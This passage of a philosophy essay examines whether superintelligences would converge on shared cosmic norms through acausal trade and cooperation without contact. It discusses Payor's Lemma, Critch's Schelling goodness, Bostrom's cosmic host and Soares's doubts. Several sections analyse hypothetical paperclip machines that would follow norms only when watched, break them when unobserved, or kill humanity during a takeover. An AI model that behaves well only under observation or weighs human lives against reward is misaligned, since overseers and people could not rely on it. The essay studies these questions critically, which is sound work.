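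One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks that powerful beings would have less interest in cooperating, though they might be unsure how powerful they are compared with others. The commenter expects a compromise to favor the powerful a bit less than their power alone would suggest. That seems more realistic than giving all beings equal weight, but such a compromise would resemble morality much less.

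### Whose utility does the law maximize?

Alexander finally identifies the pact with the moral law because utilitarians believe we ought to maximize total utility. Rice asks whose utility the pact would count. If every individual counts, a group can get a larger share by having more members. Suppose the paperclip and thumbtack machines have one vote each, and the paperclip machine makes 98 copies of itself. It and its copies now have 99 of the 100 votes. The thumbtack machine has the same incentive to copy itself, and both may end up making copies with steel they could have used for paperclips and thumbtacks.

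If the pact instead counted one superintelligence per universe, a machine whose only goal is paperclips would count as much as one that represents a trillion people, which is not what utilitarians have in mind. Most utilitarians would also count animals and anyone else who can suffer, whether or not they could join a pact or build a superintelligence that would.

Alexander expects the pact to care about such beings anyway, because altruistic species will have created some of its members, and others may bargain for good treatment of the civilizations that built them. This is possible, but depends on what the members happen to want. Rice says that if most civilizations make mistakes when giving their AIs values, the universal law will reflect those mistakes.

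### Norms instead of mergers

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that distant civilizations could influence each other's conduct but thinks shared norms matter more than individual trades. His *Acausal normalcy* (2023) argues that civilizations can reach agreement without simulating each other. Writing out an argument about another civilization takes far less computing power than simulating it and avoids an endless regress in which each side predicts the other's predictions.

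Trading with one partner at a time is also less efficient than working out what many civilizations value and producing that, which gives all of them a reason to reward it at once. Civilizations could settle on norms and refuse to take part in trades they objected to. Each would have some influence over the norms through what it chose to support or refuse. Critch thinks that what is common and what is expected would reinforce each other, because a common practice is an obvious choice for strangers who want to agree but cannot talk.

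When Critch published the essay, Dai asked why civilizations would settle on norms instead of working out their ultimate values and merging them. Critch replied that merging leaves an agent vulnerable. The parties have to decide whether to add their utility functions, multiply them or do something else, and one of them may have exaggerated its preferences to get more. Before merging, they would need some norm about how, when and how much to merge. This is a good answer because, as the 60-40 example shows, the method of combining goals can decide whether one side gets anything.

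Critch's best guess is that these norms are about respecting boundaries. A boundary is anything that roughly separates one region from another, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a network firewall. Respecting a boundary means getting the consent of whoever is on the other side before crossing it. "Get my consent before entering my home" is a norm of this kind, unlike "follow this season's fashions". At a cosmic scale, such norms would require aliens to get some form of consent from us before visiting Earth, and distant civilizations to do the same before filling our region with copies of themselves.

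Critch does not argue at length for this guess. Boundaries have the advantage of existing independently of anyone's tastes, so very different minds could notice them and expect others to notice them too. But being easy to notice is not enough, because "take whatever you can reach" is also simple, and a strong civilization might prefer it. Another reader asked why aliens would bother to get humans' consent when humans have so little to offer them, and the essay has no detailed answer.

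Critch thinks moral philosophers have long been doing a rough version of this inquiry by asking what beings who reflect on how to behave would conclude. For example, someone might support a norm after asking whether others who reflected on it in the same way would support it. On this view, some ordinary human values may already be norms that distant civilizations share.

### How a group can prove that it will cooperate

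This reasoning looks circular. If I will cooperate only once I know that you will, and you will cooperate only once you know that I will, perhaps neither of us ever starts. Critch's answer relies on Payor's Lemma, a result in mathematical logic due to James Payor. Let x be the statement that everyone in a group cooperates, and let □x mean that the group can prove x. The lemma is:

If it is provable that □(□x → x) → x, then x is provable.

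Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) explains it in terms of trust. Call a group trustworthy if, whenever it can prove that it will cooperate, it does cooperate. This is the part □x → x. The lemma applies to groups that will cooperate once they have proved that they are trustworthy, and the proof goes as follows:

1. A group that cooperates is trustworthy, since trustworthiness only requires it to cooperate in certain circumstances.
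2. So if the group can prove that it will cooperate, it can prove that it is trustworthy.
3. By assumption, it cooperates if it can prove that it is trustworthy. So if it can prove that it will cooperate, it does cooperate, and that is what being trustworthy means.
4. The group has now proved that it is trustworthy.
5. By the same assumption, it cooperates.

No member has to go first or simulate another. The members also don't need identical code, unlike programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Earlier proofs of this kind used the better-known Löb's theorem. According to Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), the new approach is roughly three times as efficient, measured by the length and complexity of the proofs.

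The lemma shows that conditional cooperation can be consistent, but its assumption is demanding. Every member must already be disposed to cooperate on the basis of proven trustworthiness, and the group must be able to prove that its members have this disposition. The paperclip machine can only guess what distant minds are like, so it could not prove this about them. LessWrong's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, describes a version for uncertain agents as something that might work out. The lemma also doesn't restrict what the group cooperates to do, so it would apply equally well to conquerors dividing up a planet.

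Critch rejects the hope that such norms would make AI safe, and strongly suspects that they are "not so compelling that AI technologies would automatically discover and obey them". People don't automatically follow them either. A much more capable system might be better at discovering the norms, but it could cause irreversible harm first. In Nesov's scenario, the paperclip maximizer kills humans before it works out that it should care about them.

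### One optimal compromise, or many?

Some supporters of ECL have claimed that it implies a single best ethics. In a comment on *Acausal normalcy*, one of them says that there is one optimal compromise morality, and that anyone who deviates from it misses out on gains from trade. On this view, an agent's own values should have very little influence on how it acts, because they are only one sample of the values in the universe. The agent should mostly act on its best estimate of what everyone wants and what resources they each have.

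A critic in another discussion on the EA Forum objected that each agent's compromise covers only the agents whose decisions are correlated with its own, and that these differ from one agent to the next. Suppose a paperclip machine's decisions are correlated with a thumbtack machine's, and the thumbtack machine's with a staple machine's, but the paperclip and staple machines reason too differently for their decisions to be correlated. The paperclip and staple machines each have a reason to make thumbtacks but not each other's products, while the thumbtack machine has a reason to make both paperclips and staples, so each machine has a different compromise. The critic thought everyone could share one compromise only if all agents were correlated with each other to exactly the same degree, which is extremely unlikely.

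The supporter replied that sharing this way of reasoning is enough to coordinate agents, because they all try to work out what everyone else wants and then act on the same compromise. The critic answered that he accepted the reasoning too and would still defect against the supporter in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because he did not believe their decisions were correlated. This objection is hard to answer, because agents can accept the same theory without making correlated decisions. A second commenter on Critch's essay thinks the set of agents whose decisions are linked in this way is fairly small.

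Even if the objection is right, superintelligences could still have reason to fund things they all value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* considers agents who each value some things that nobody else does and some things that all of them value. If you move $1 from something only you value to something that all the agents correlated with you value too, they will do the same. You lose $1 of spending on your private project and gain what all of them contribute to the shared one. With a million such agents, a shared project could be worth funding even if you valued each dollar spent on it a thousand times less than a dollar spent on your own. Agents with different partners could each reason this way without adopting a universal compromise. But this requires something that they all value, and a machine that values only paperclips may have nothing in common with the others.

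## Whether the norms agreed on would be moral

If cosmic norms exist and superintelligences follow them, whether that is convergence on morality depends on what "morality" means. It can mean what is worth valuing for its own sake, or rules that agents with different aims accept because they all do better that way. The moral convergence claim is about what is worth valuing, but the incentive argument, if it works, leads to rules of mutual benefit.

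### What is worth valuing and what agents agree to

Dai keeps these two senses apart in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, which lists six views about what moral facts there might be:

1. There are facts about what everyone should value. Most species that manage to build intergalactic civilizations discover them and end up with similar preferences.
2. There are such facts, and part of most minds finds them motivating, but that part lacks full control. Most intelligent beings end up with some shared moral values and some values of their own.
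3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and vague intuitions into consistent preferences.
4. There are no facts of that kind either, but each person who reflected for long enough would settle on one set of values.
5. Even one person's reflection could end in very different places, depending on something as trivial as whether they had a cup of coffee first.
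6. There are no normative facts at all, not even about what is rational.

Dai says the list is about what one should value, and that the first view is not meant to cover most intelligent beings merging their preferences through "some kind of grand acausal bargain".

Such a bargain could happen under most of Dai's six views. It would be least useful under the first, because civilizations that already wanted the same things would have little to bargain about. So learning that superintelligences everywhere obey the same rules would not show that there are facts about what everyone should value. If we also learned that they had to bargain to reach those rules, that would be some evidence against the first view.

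The two kinds of morality can be hard to distinguish by an AI's behavior alone. One LessWrong member imagined two AIs, Angel-4 and DeepSaint-2, that both decide not to occupy many star systems. Angel-4 expects something in return, perhaps from earlier aliens through acausal trade or from a simulator that rewards good behavior. DeepSaint-2 cares about the alien civilizations that would otherwise never arise, or would have too few resources when they did.

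The two AIs behave alike only while Angel-4's incentive and DeepSaint-2's value favor the same act. If both learned that nobody would ever repay them, Angel-4 would lose its reason to stay out of those systems, but DeepSaint-2 would still have its own. If they learned instead that life could never arise there, DeepSaint-2 might move in, while Angel-4 would stay away as long as its partners still wanted it to.

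The same LessWrong member doubted that decision theory had much to do with modern human ethics, since the United Nations made genocide a crime in 1948, two years before the prisoner's dilemma was formulated. This is weak evidence, because people can respond to the benefits of cooperation long before anyone writes down a theory of them. Human morality may well have begun as something like a bargain, even if many people now value fairness for its own sake.

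### What the norms would contain

Everyone could agree to norms that contained little we would recognize as moral. When Critch proposed that distant civilizations would settle on shared norms, Dai replied that many of the parties might exist by accident. Dai thinks humanity runs a very high risk of losing control of its AIs and sees no reason to think we are unusual. If so, most of the agents with something to trade might be AIs with goals that nobody intended, and it is hard to say what they would agree on.

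Suppose there are 100 civilizations with equal resources. Ten kept control of their AIs, and all ten want conscious beings to live well. Each of the other 90 accidentally built a machine whose goal is to make some product, and no two of these machines have the same goal. If a compromise gave each goal a share of the resources in proportion to its support, welfare would get 10% and each of the other goals would get 1%. Welfare would be by far the most popular goal, but 90% of the resources would still go to making products such as paperclips and staples.

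The norms might also depend on facts about the cosmos that we don't know. One commenter on Critch's essay suggested that most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals, the kind found in some seashells. There would then be a norm against spirals that humans knew nothing about. The commenter expects some overlap between cosmic norms and human moral philosophy, because both are partly attempts to spell out rules that benefit everyone, but thinks human philosophy also has biases from our species and planet. A paperclip machine that learned of the norm against spirals would have the same kind of reason to obey it as to obey a norm against killing.

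Critch has since argued that some of the norms' content would be familiar. His *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026) uses the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. If two people agree to meet in Paris tomorrow and then lose touch, both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon. Critch imagines asking beings from a huge variety of civilizations whether stealing is good or bad, where they all try to give the most common answer.

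Critch defines stealing as taking resources across another agent's boundaries without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. There is a short argument that very different minds, asked whether stealing is good or bad, would answer "bad". Individuals, groups, and groups of groups all have to be able to count on their resources if they are to make plans. It is hard to describe a civilization that flourishes on the rule that stealing is good. Critch thinks that very different minds would notice this asymmetry between the two answers, expect others to notice it, and answer accordingly.

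Critch's claim is about what beings would say in a hypothetical guessing game, and he stresses that calling something "Schelling-good" is not the same as calling it good. Beings can also recognize the common answer without living by it. Critch recalls that in communities where he grew up, everyone would have predicted the answer that premarital sex is bad, but most people had premarital sex. He also concludes only that stealing counts against a plan, other things being equal.

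Even so, the answer may depend on who is in the population. One commenter pointed out that people who use AI coding agents constantly shut down the ones that go wrong and take back their resources. A civilization might consist of countless agents serving one central superintelligence, and it might have conquered its planet. The commenter thinks such a civilization could regard stealing as good or never think of it as a moral question. The accidental AIs that Dai worries about might well be organized this way.

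Another commenter thought that a society that robs outsiders would find the question badly put, because it would say that stealing from members is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch answers that groups are themselves members of larger groups, so theft between them does the same kind of damage on a larger scale. This is convincing when the groups will keep dealing with each other and each can help or harm the other, but much less so when one side can take everything at once and has no further use for the other.

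### Those who have nothing to offer

If agents accept norms because doing so benefits them, the norms will tend to favor those who can give or withhold the most. Bostrom allows that cosmic norms may reflect preferences weighted by resources or power. He adds that we should not insist on the voting system that seems fairest to us if the cosmic order uses another.

The commenter who thought of the spirals sees two ways humans could lose out. Agents with little to fear from others have less reason to be nice to them. It is also unclear who counts as one of the "others". Humans may not be advanced enough, or our treatment of animals may already have marked us as defectors whom others may exploit in turn.

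Philosophers have run into the same problem in trying to derive morality from self-interest. In his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*, David Gauthier argued that moral rules are the constraints rational people would accept to further their own aims, because each person does better when everyone accepts them. People disposed to cooperate with other cooperators can join ventures that are closed to known cheats. This is much like the incentive argument, with neighbors in place of distant civilizations. But Gauthier's argument gives people no reason to restrain themselves toward those who can do nothing for them, and he accepted that animals and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality of this kind. Many readers have concluded that morality must involve more than mutual benefit, since a helpless person seems to have as strong a claim not to be killed as anyone else.

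Gauthier did add that people may not enter a bargain from a position they gained by making others worse off, for example by robbing them first. His reason was that victims would not willingly keep to a deal that rewarded the robbery, so the rule protects the weak only when the robber will need their cooperation later. It does not protect people from the paperclip machine, which needs nothing from them once it has killed them.

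Bostrom asks whether his own account comes too close to saying that the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must. He replies that norms protecting the weak can arise even when the powerful have more influence over norms. An elite faction might offer ordinary people protections in return for their support against a rival faction. Some powerful agents may also care about the weak, and they can push for protective norms and spend their own resources on people the norms leave out.

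He thinks we might even have some say in what the cosmic norms are. We might gain it through our own resources, receive it under a kind of cosmic welfare norm, or be given it by someone with influence to spare. But he expects our say to be quite modest, because "the world is big and we are small".

The example of the elite faction doesn't apply to those who have nothing to offer, because the faction needs ordinary people's support. If a superintelligence needed human support, we would be in a much better position than the one we worry about. The weak have more hope of protection from altruists. The number of altruists depends on which goals are common among the powerful, but a few could be enough if protecting the weak takes few resources. In the example of the 100 civilizations, the ten that care about welfare could give the other 90 part of their share in return for leaving inhabited planets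 alone.

Bostrom mentions rescuing a bumblebee that has strayed into your house as a small way of cooperating with whatever else is out there. Most people who do this give up a minute of their time, and they might hesitate if it required a large sacrifice.

### Would it pay to spare humanity?

The survival of humanity is a hard case for the idea that cosmic norms would be moral. Almost any morality that people recognize forbids killing billions of people to make slightly more paperclips. If cosmic norms allowed a superintelligence to do that, it would be strange to call them moral.

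Nate Soares, who helped develop functional decision theory, thinks that it and similar theories give us no such protection. He was answering people who hoped on game-theoretic grounds that even a paperclip machine would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies. He says they mistake a way of getting what one wants for a friendly disposition. An agent that takes only the closed box in Newcomb's problem will take both boxes in a variant where the closed box is filled whatever the agent does, because its choice no longer affects what is in it. For the same reason, it would defect against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

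Soares thinks that humans who build a superintelligence they don't understand are in much the same position as the rock. The machine has a reason to reward us for switching it on only if we would have left it off had it not intended to reward us. Suppose people examine a machine, can't follow most of its reasoning, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will give them half the universe. That is worth a quarter of the universe on average, so they release it. But the same guess would have led them to release a machine that intended to cheat them, and that machine would end up with twice as many paperclips as one that gave them half. To tell the two machines apart, people would need to understand artificial minds extremely well. Soares suspects that they could then build a machine that was on their side, so they would not need the deal.

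A kind civilization in another universe could offer to make paperclips if the paperclip machine spared us, but Soares doubts that this would be a good use of the civilization's resources. To secure half of the machine's universe for us, the civilization would have to fill about half a universe with paperclips, and it could use the same resources to create flourishing lives at home. Soares is no more hopeful about simulators. A simulator might reward the machine for sparing us, but it might just as well reward it for pursuing its own goal skillfully or for building giant gold obelisks.

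The main reply is that much of this is true but beside the point. One critic agrees that decision theory will not get us a large share of the universe, but claims that an AI with bad goals is somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living humans want. Soares puts one star system at about 10^-24 of everything the AI could reach. By that figure, even a trillionth would be a trillion star systems.

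A machine that values every paperclip equally might spare us for a very small chance of a reward, though not just because it would give up little by doing so. Suppose that leaving our star system alone means giving up 10^-24 of its resources, and that somebody might reward it with the equivalent of a trillionth of them. It should spare us if it thinks the chance of this reward is more than one in a trillion. Soares says a superintelligence could be confident that the chance is lower than that. About 80 coin tosses' worth of evidence would bring a probability down to 10^-24, and he thinks a machine that could scan our brains and devote a star's resources to studying us could become that confident that we had not understood it.

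This answer is good if the deal is with us, but weaker if the deal is with unknown parties whom the machine cannot examine. The machine then also has to consider the chance that somebody would reward it for *not* sparing us, for instance because they want our planet turned into obelisks. Its choice depends on how much more it can expect from those who want us alive than from those who want something else done with our star system, and nobody has a good way to estimate a difference that small.

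Another reply resembles Nesov's idea of trade between histories. Humans who built a safe superintelligence in some branches of quantum reality might give up resources to save those who failed in others. Soares points out that the survivors would have trouble working out which goals had won elsewhere. If humans survive in 1% of branches, while the goal of making paperclips wins in another 1%, obelisks in another 1%, and so on, the survivors would have to offer a mixture of everything. He grants that they might give up some stars so that humans in many other branches could each have an asteroid, but only if arranging the trade took few resources and the last few stars were worth much less to them than the first.

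One participant in the discussion thinks that additional stars quickly become less valuable. They would rather have a guaranteed utopia for 100 million people, including themselves and their loved ones, than a 99% chance of human extinction and a 1% chance of any outcome, however good. People with such preferences would gladly give up many stars in the branches where they succeeded to be safer in the ones where they failed. This makes the trade more plausible, but it doesn't settle whom to compensate or with what.

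Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, is far more optimistic. In an infinite multiverse there are infinitely many humans and infinitely many badly aligned AIs, so Noosphere89 concludes the two sides have equal bargaining power and would each get half. But infinite numbers on both sides don't settle how to divide anything. There are infinitely many multiples of 1,000 and infinitely many other whole numbers, yet it would be odd to say that half of all whole numbers are multiples of 1,000. As a commenter replied, we can give different weights to different parts of an infinite multiverse, and humans and AIs could then have very unequal power.

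A further suggestion relies on an extreme form of updatelessness, in which an agent chooses as if it did not yet know which agent it was. Such an agent would have to take humans into account, since it might turn out to be one. This proposal is the closest of all to ordinary moral thinking, in which people often ask how things would look from someone else's position. It also requires the most of the paperclip machine, which knows that it wants paperclips and has no obvious reason to choose as if it didn't. Its proposer called it the most plausible way for this kind of theory to help us but did not think it likely.

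Even if some of these deals worked, they might not give us what morality requires. The critic who expects AIs to spend a tiny fraction of their resources on humans also thinks hundreds of millions of people could die first, in a conflict with the AI or because it was rushing to beat other AIs. Most of the rest might then have to choose between being frozen and being killed. Soares thinks the machine might kill everyone and keep scans of our brains in case aliens want to buy them. It could then keep every promise it made to those aliens, even though it had killed everyone and sold their brain scans.

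### If cosmic norms are part of what morality is

Bostrom suggests that cosmic norms, or an idealized version of them, are part of what morality is. If he is right, a superintelligence that followed them would to that extent be acting morally, whatever its motives, and agreement on cosmic norms would be convergence on morality by definition.

This follows from how Bostrom thinks about human norms. If a group's moral norms are the slightly corrected patterns in what its members praise and blame, there can be plain facts about what those norms are, so he says moral realism may be true on some definitions. Critch similarly says that whether stealing is Schelling-bad has the same answer no matter who is asking, and he thinks this is arguably a limited form of moral realism. But in both cases the facts depend on what minds in general approve of or would say, while the moral convergence claim was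 about truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks.

A serious objection is that even a bad agreement would count as right. Suppose the strongest civilizations have agreed that anyone may take a planet from inhabitants who can't pay to keep it. If cosmic norms settle what is right, taking Earth would be permissible, and anyone who called it wrong would be mistaken. Critics have long made the same objection to the view that acts are right because God commands them, since God might have commanded cruelty.

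Idealizing the norms would remove bad bargains that rest on factual errors. It would remove the rule about planets if the strong civilizations accepted it only because they wrongly believed that the inhabitants felt nothing, but not if they know that the inhabitants suffer and don't care. Bostrom also suggests that a rule may have to help regulate and harmonize dealings between agents to count as moral. The rule about planets might meet that condition too, because it could keep the strong from fighting each other over planets.

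Bostrom also questions the claim that if our society had developed the norm "might makes right", it would have been permissible to treat powerless people however we liked. He thinks this may be false because words like "wrong" may be what the philosopher Saul Kripke called rigid designators, expressions that refer to the same thing in every possible situation. A standard example is "water", which refers to H₂O. If the rivers had been full of some other clear liquid that people called "water", it still would not have been water in our sense of the word. Similarly, people in the might-makes-right society might say something true when they call it "permissible" to enslave the weak, but they would mean something different by the word, so their statement would have no bearing on whether slavery is permissible.

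This is a reasonable reply when the comparison is between our society and one that might have existed, but it creates a problem for the idea that following cosmic norms is moral by definition. If human norms fix what we mean by "wrong", then taking the planets is wrong whatever the strong civilizations have agreed, so a superintelligence that follows their agreement has converged on something other than morality. If "wrong" refers instead to what the actual cosmic norms forbid, then following them is moral by definition, but fixing the word's reference this way also makes taking the planets permissible if those norms allow it.

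A defender could say that the actual cosmic norms protect the weak, so the problem never arises. That may be true, but someone would have to show it by finding out what the norms contain, and the definition would not help them do that.

Bostrom asks what depends on whether the norms are moral, and suspects that disputes between moral realists and their opponents may come from minor and partly arbitrary choices of definition. Whether the norms are called moral makes little difference to people whose planet is being taken. But the claim that superintelligences would converge on morality was supposed to give us some idea of how they would treat us, and it can't do that if "morality" means whatever they agree on.

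## Whether the incentive argument escapes the orthogonality thesis

Even if cosmic norms aren't moral, they could matter a great deal to us if they kept a superintelligence from acting on bad goals. Whether this hope conflicts with the orthogonality thesis depends on what people mean when they cite it. They may mean that a superintelligence could have bad final goals, that it probably would, or that it would do harm if it did.

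### Bad goals and bad conduct

The incentive argument gives no reason to doubt that a superintelligence could have bad goals. It assumes that a machine could have paperclips as its only goal and be extremely good at getting them, since the incentive is supposed to change how such a machine behaves. The argument is therefore compatible with the orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's strict sense. The incentive doesn't make bad goals less likely either, because rewards for good conduct don't make the builders of a superintelligence any more skilled.

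The incentive argument avoids the orthogonality thesis because its defenders dispute only that bad goals lead to harmful conduct, which is not part of the thesis. Even if they are right, the machine's goals would be just as bad.

Suppose the paperclip machine could turn an inhabited planet into 2 units of paperclips. According to the moral convergence claim, the machine would leave the planet alone because it no longer wanted paperclips above all else. According to the incentive argument, it would leave the planet alone because it expected its restraint to lead to 5 units elsewhere. Now suppose a stronger civilization offers 10 units to have the planet destroyed. The morally reformed machine would refuse, but the other would accept because it still wants the most paperclips, and destroying the planet would now yield more than sparing it.

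Bostrom thinks that how cooperative a new AI is plausibly matters more to the cosmic host than what the AI wants, so the host could be quite content with an obedient AI whose goal is to make paperclips. An AI's cooperativeness may depend partly on its decision theory and partly on how easily its goals can be satisfied.

### Following norms as a means to almost any end

If sparing planets is a good way to get more paperclips, it might also be a good way to get more staples or more proofs of theorems. The incentive argument is therefore a proposed case of instrumental convergence, in which agents with many different goals have reason to use the same means. Familiar cases are survival and gathering resources. Bostrom points out that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize the instrumental reasons it actually has. If there is a good instrumental reason to follow cosmic norms, a superintelligence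 should be better than we are at seeing it.

Philosophers have often reached hopeful conclusions by reasoning from what agents need whatever their aims, and Sharadin (2025) gives several examples in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. On a common reading, Immanuel Kant argued that we have a duty to sometimes help others, because beings with limited powers will need help themselves, whatever their aims. John Rawls based his principles of justice partly on goods that people would want whatever their idea of a good life. Bostrom used the same kind of reasoning to reach a frightening conclusion about machines, and the incentive argument tries to use it to reach a hopeful one. But Kant's version relies on our limited powers. A superintelligence might need nobody's help in its own region, though it would still need help in places it could never reach.

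Recent critics think even the familiar cases are weaker than usually supposed. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what it is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. Similarly, the goodwill of distant civilizations could be useful to nearly every agent and still not be worth pursuing.

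Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. Each detailed way the world could turn out gets a random value, with no bias toward any of them. In a single choice between any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. She might gather resources, or she might not because she dislikes the worlds in which she does.

When Sia has more options or makes several choices in a row, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that allow her more choices later. In many cases, she is also more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. These biases are not toward survival or power. For example, Sia would probably choose Russian roulette over a safe option that ended the game if surviving let her make the same choice again. Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains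 some truth but is "mostly false".

If we apply this directly to cosmic norms, Sia is as likely to break them as to follow them. Her bias toward having more choices might even make her less likely to follow them, because norms rule some choices out.

However, Gallow gets even odds by assuming that the results of each act do not depend on what Sia turns out to want. People who reward good conduct could find out what she wants and provide it. Suppose breaking the norms leads to one fixed outcome. If following them leads to another fixed outcome, half of all random agents will follow them. But if following them leads to whichever of nine other outcomes the agent likes best, and all ten outcomes are equally likely to be an agent's favorite, nine agents in ten will follow them.

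Sharadin describes an extreme case of this, a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Everyone has a reason to press the button, whatever they want. A host that worked out each agent's goals and served them would resemble the button. A resource like iron, by contrast, is useless for many goals, so in this respect there could be a better case for convergence on following norms than on gathering resources. But the host would have to know what each agent wanted and be able to supply it. A superintelligence that broke the norms could also arrange its own region however it liked, so the host would have to offer something the superintelligence could not get for itself.

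Sharadin's main objection is that an act serves a goal only relative to some alternative. Whatever a man named Brett wants, eating people will probably serve it better than eating poison. This is little cause for alarm, because he will almost never face that choice. Similarly, acquiring extreme amounts of resources serves almost any goal better than acquiring none, but often no better than acquiring a moderate amount. A dollar is as good as a million dollars to someone who only wants a stick of gum. Even for an open-ended goal like calculating the digits of pi, *pursuing* extreme resources may be harder than pursuing moderate ones and may go wrong in worse ways.

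This objection also applies to the incentive argument. Following cosmic norms serves almost any goal better than being switched off by a simulator for breaking them, but the machine usually has a third option, which is to follow the norms when that serves its goals and break them otherwise. Full compliance is better than this only if others would respond to the exceptions, or if the machine's exceptions are evidence that distant agents are making exceptions too.

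The point about easy goals is less damaging. A machine that wanted one paperclip would gain little from goodwill in other galaxies, but it would also have much less use for our planet than a machine that wanted as many as possible. Machines that always want more tend to be the most dangerous, and they are also the easiest for others to reward. So the incentive only has to work for the goals that would lead to harm. The exception is a machine that wants endless paperclips only in its own region.

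Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of an AI's goals, and that philosophers are still investigating the strength of convergence arguments. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends these arguments. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose a position that offers everything another does and more, and is almost certain to choose it if it extends the agent's options in every direction.

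But Tarsney also proves that power cannot rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what agents will choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4 and leave the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one should take the first position, which lets it rule out the bad outcome. An agent that is happy with only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome instead of 1/9.

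Machines could disagree about cosmic norms for the same reason. A machine that mainly wants to avoid a few disasters, such as an attack by a stronger civilization, has a reason to want norms that everyone follows, because they make those disasters less likely. A machine that cares about only one spectacular outcome may have to break the norms to have any chance of getting it. We can't say which attitude would be more common without knowing more about the machines' goals.

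Tarsney adds that near-absolute power would tempt most agents that maximize expected value, unless their prospects without it were already very good or seeking it would require too great a sacrifice. We could infer much less from convergence arguments in a world with many powerful agents where none could hope for such power. A superintelligence could be in both situations at once, with near-absolute power in its own region and none beyond it. The less it cares about what happens beyond its region, the more we should expect it to behave like an agent that doesn't need anyone else.

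### How long the compliance would last

A machine that follows norms because they serve its goals will stop following them when they no longer do, for instance because it has grown stronger than its neighbors or has learned that nobody is watching.

Learning more can weaken the machine's incentive to behave well if that incentive depends on uncertainty, but it can also strengthen it. If an older civilization is on its way and will be able to tell what the machine has done, the machine has more reason to behave well once it learns this. Bostrom notes that a better-informed agent should be more likely to follow cosmic norms if the prudential reasons for doing so are robust.

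Suppose the paperclip machine thinks there is a 50% chance that a simulator is watching it. Following the norms means giving up 10 units of paperclips, and a simulator would reward it with 100. If it has to decide without knowing whether anyone is watching, following the norms gains it ½ × 100 − 10, or 40 units on average. But if it can first find out without giving up any paperclips, it can follow the norms only when someone is watching, which gains it ½ × (100 − 10), or 45 units on average. It will therefore check first and break the norms if no one is watching, which it thinks is 50% likely.

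Tarsney points out that free information generally cannot reduce an agent's options, because the agent can always act as if it had not received it. But Bostrom notes that the usual models in which information never hurts assume that others can't see into the agent's mind. Suppose the simulator can predict the machine and rewards it only if it would follow the norms even after learning that nobody was watching. A machine that would break them when unwatched now gets nothing, while one that commits beforehand to following them either way still expects 40 units.

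Gallow's similar example, Pay for Ignorance, also shows what a machine might do if it could not commit itself. Sia wants only paperclips, and a predictor that is never wrong has studied her program. If it predicted that she would hand over 1 paperclip at the end of the game, it has already awarded her 100. Before she chooses whether to hand over the paperclip, she can give up 90 to avoid learning what it predicted.

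Suppose that Sia follows evidential decision theory. Once she knows the prediction, handing over the paperclip is no longer evidence that she has received the 100, so she will keep the paperclip. If she expects this of herself, she will give up the 90 to stay ignorant. She then hands over the 1 and ends up with 9 paperclips, instead of the 0 she would otherwise expect. But if she can stick to a plan, or force her future self to carry it out, she can keep the 90, learn the prediction, hand over the 1 anyway, and end up with 99.

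A paperclip machine that foresaw losing its reason to comply would have an incentive to commit itself to complying before it learned more. It would then keep complying even after it learned that it was unwatched or much stronger than everyone else. This is a good answer to Bostrom's worry that a better-informed agent may lose its prudential reasons, provided that others can predict the machine's policy and care about that policy. A simulator that cared only about what happened in its own simulation, for example, would have no reason to reward good conduct elsewhere.

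The timing of the commitment is a further problem. If Sia found herself at the last choice, already knowing the prediction, she would have no earlier plan to stick to and would keep the paperclip. A superintelligence might start out in much the same position, already knowing from its training that humans were weak and that nobody had found any other civilization nearby. Only an updateless machine would still comply. It is much harder to explain why a machine would honor a commitment it never made than why it would commit itself to future choices.

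### When conduct changes what the machine wants

Compliance could outlast the incentive if following the norms led the machine to change its final goal. In a value merger, it would make this change deliberately. Bostrom describes a simpler case, in which an agent loses good deals because nobody trusts it to keep its word. The agent could solve this by giving itself the final goal of keeping its commitments, then letting others verify the change.

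If the paperclip machine really rewrote itself to want thumbtacks as well, it would keep making them even if the thumbtack machine later disappeared. But it would have agreed to the change only because it expected to get more paperclips that way. If its partner had wanted staples instead, it would now care about staples. The values that merged machines share therefore depend on what each wanted at the start, whereas the moral convergence claim is that every starting point leads to the same values. The merged machine would also be the kind of agent the orthogonality thesis allows, since it would be highly intelligent and want only paperclips and thumbtacks.

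The machine has most reason to change its goal when its partners can inspect it, since distant partners gain just as much if it only acts as though it shared their goals. However, Bostrom suggests that a hard maximizing mindset might itself be wrong, and that how an agent reaches a decision may matter as well as the decision. If cosmic norms prohibited that mindset, a machine that followed them only for the sake of paperclips would still be violating them. It would then have an incentive to become an agent that cared about others, but only if someone could detect the difference.

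Intrinsification might also change the machine's values gradually, by turning good conduct from a means into an end. Bostrom compares the conscious self to a village elder who can overrule the tribe for a while but eventually has to satisfy it. In machine-learning terms, the self is like a policy that rewards and punishments keep adjusting. A machine that still learned this way, and lived among civilizations that reliably rewarded good conduct, might come to value good conduct for its own sake.

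This is much less likely to happen through cooperation without contact, because the machine never receives the rewards, so they can't reinforce its behavior. If distant agents make paperclips in another galaxy, the machine can at most infer that the paperclips exist.

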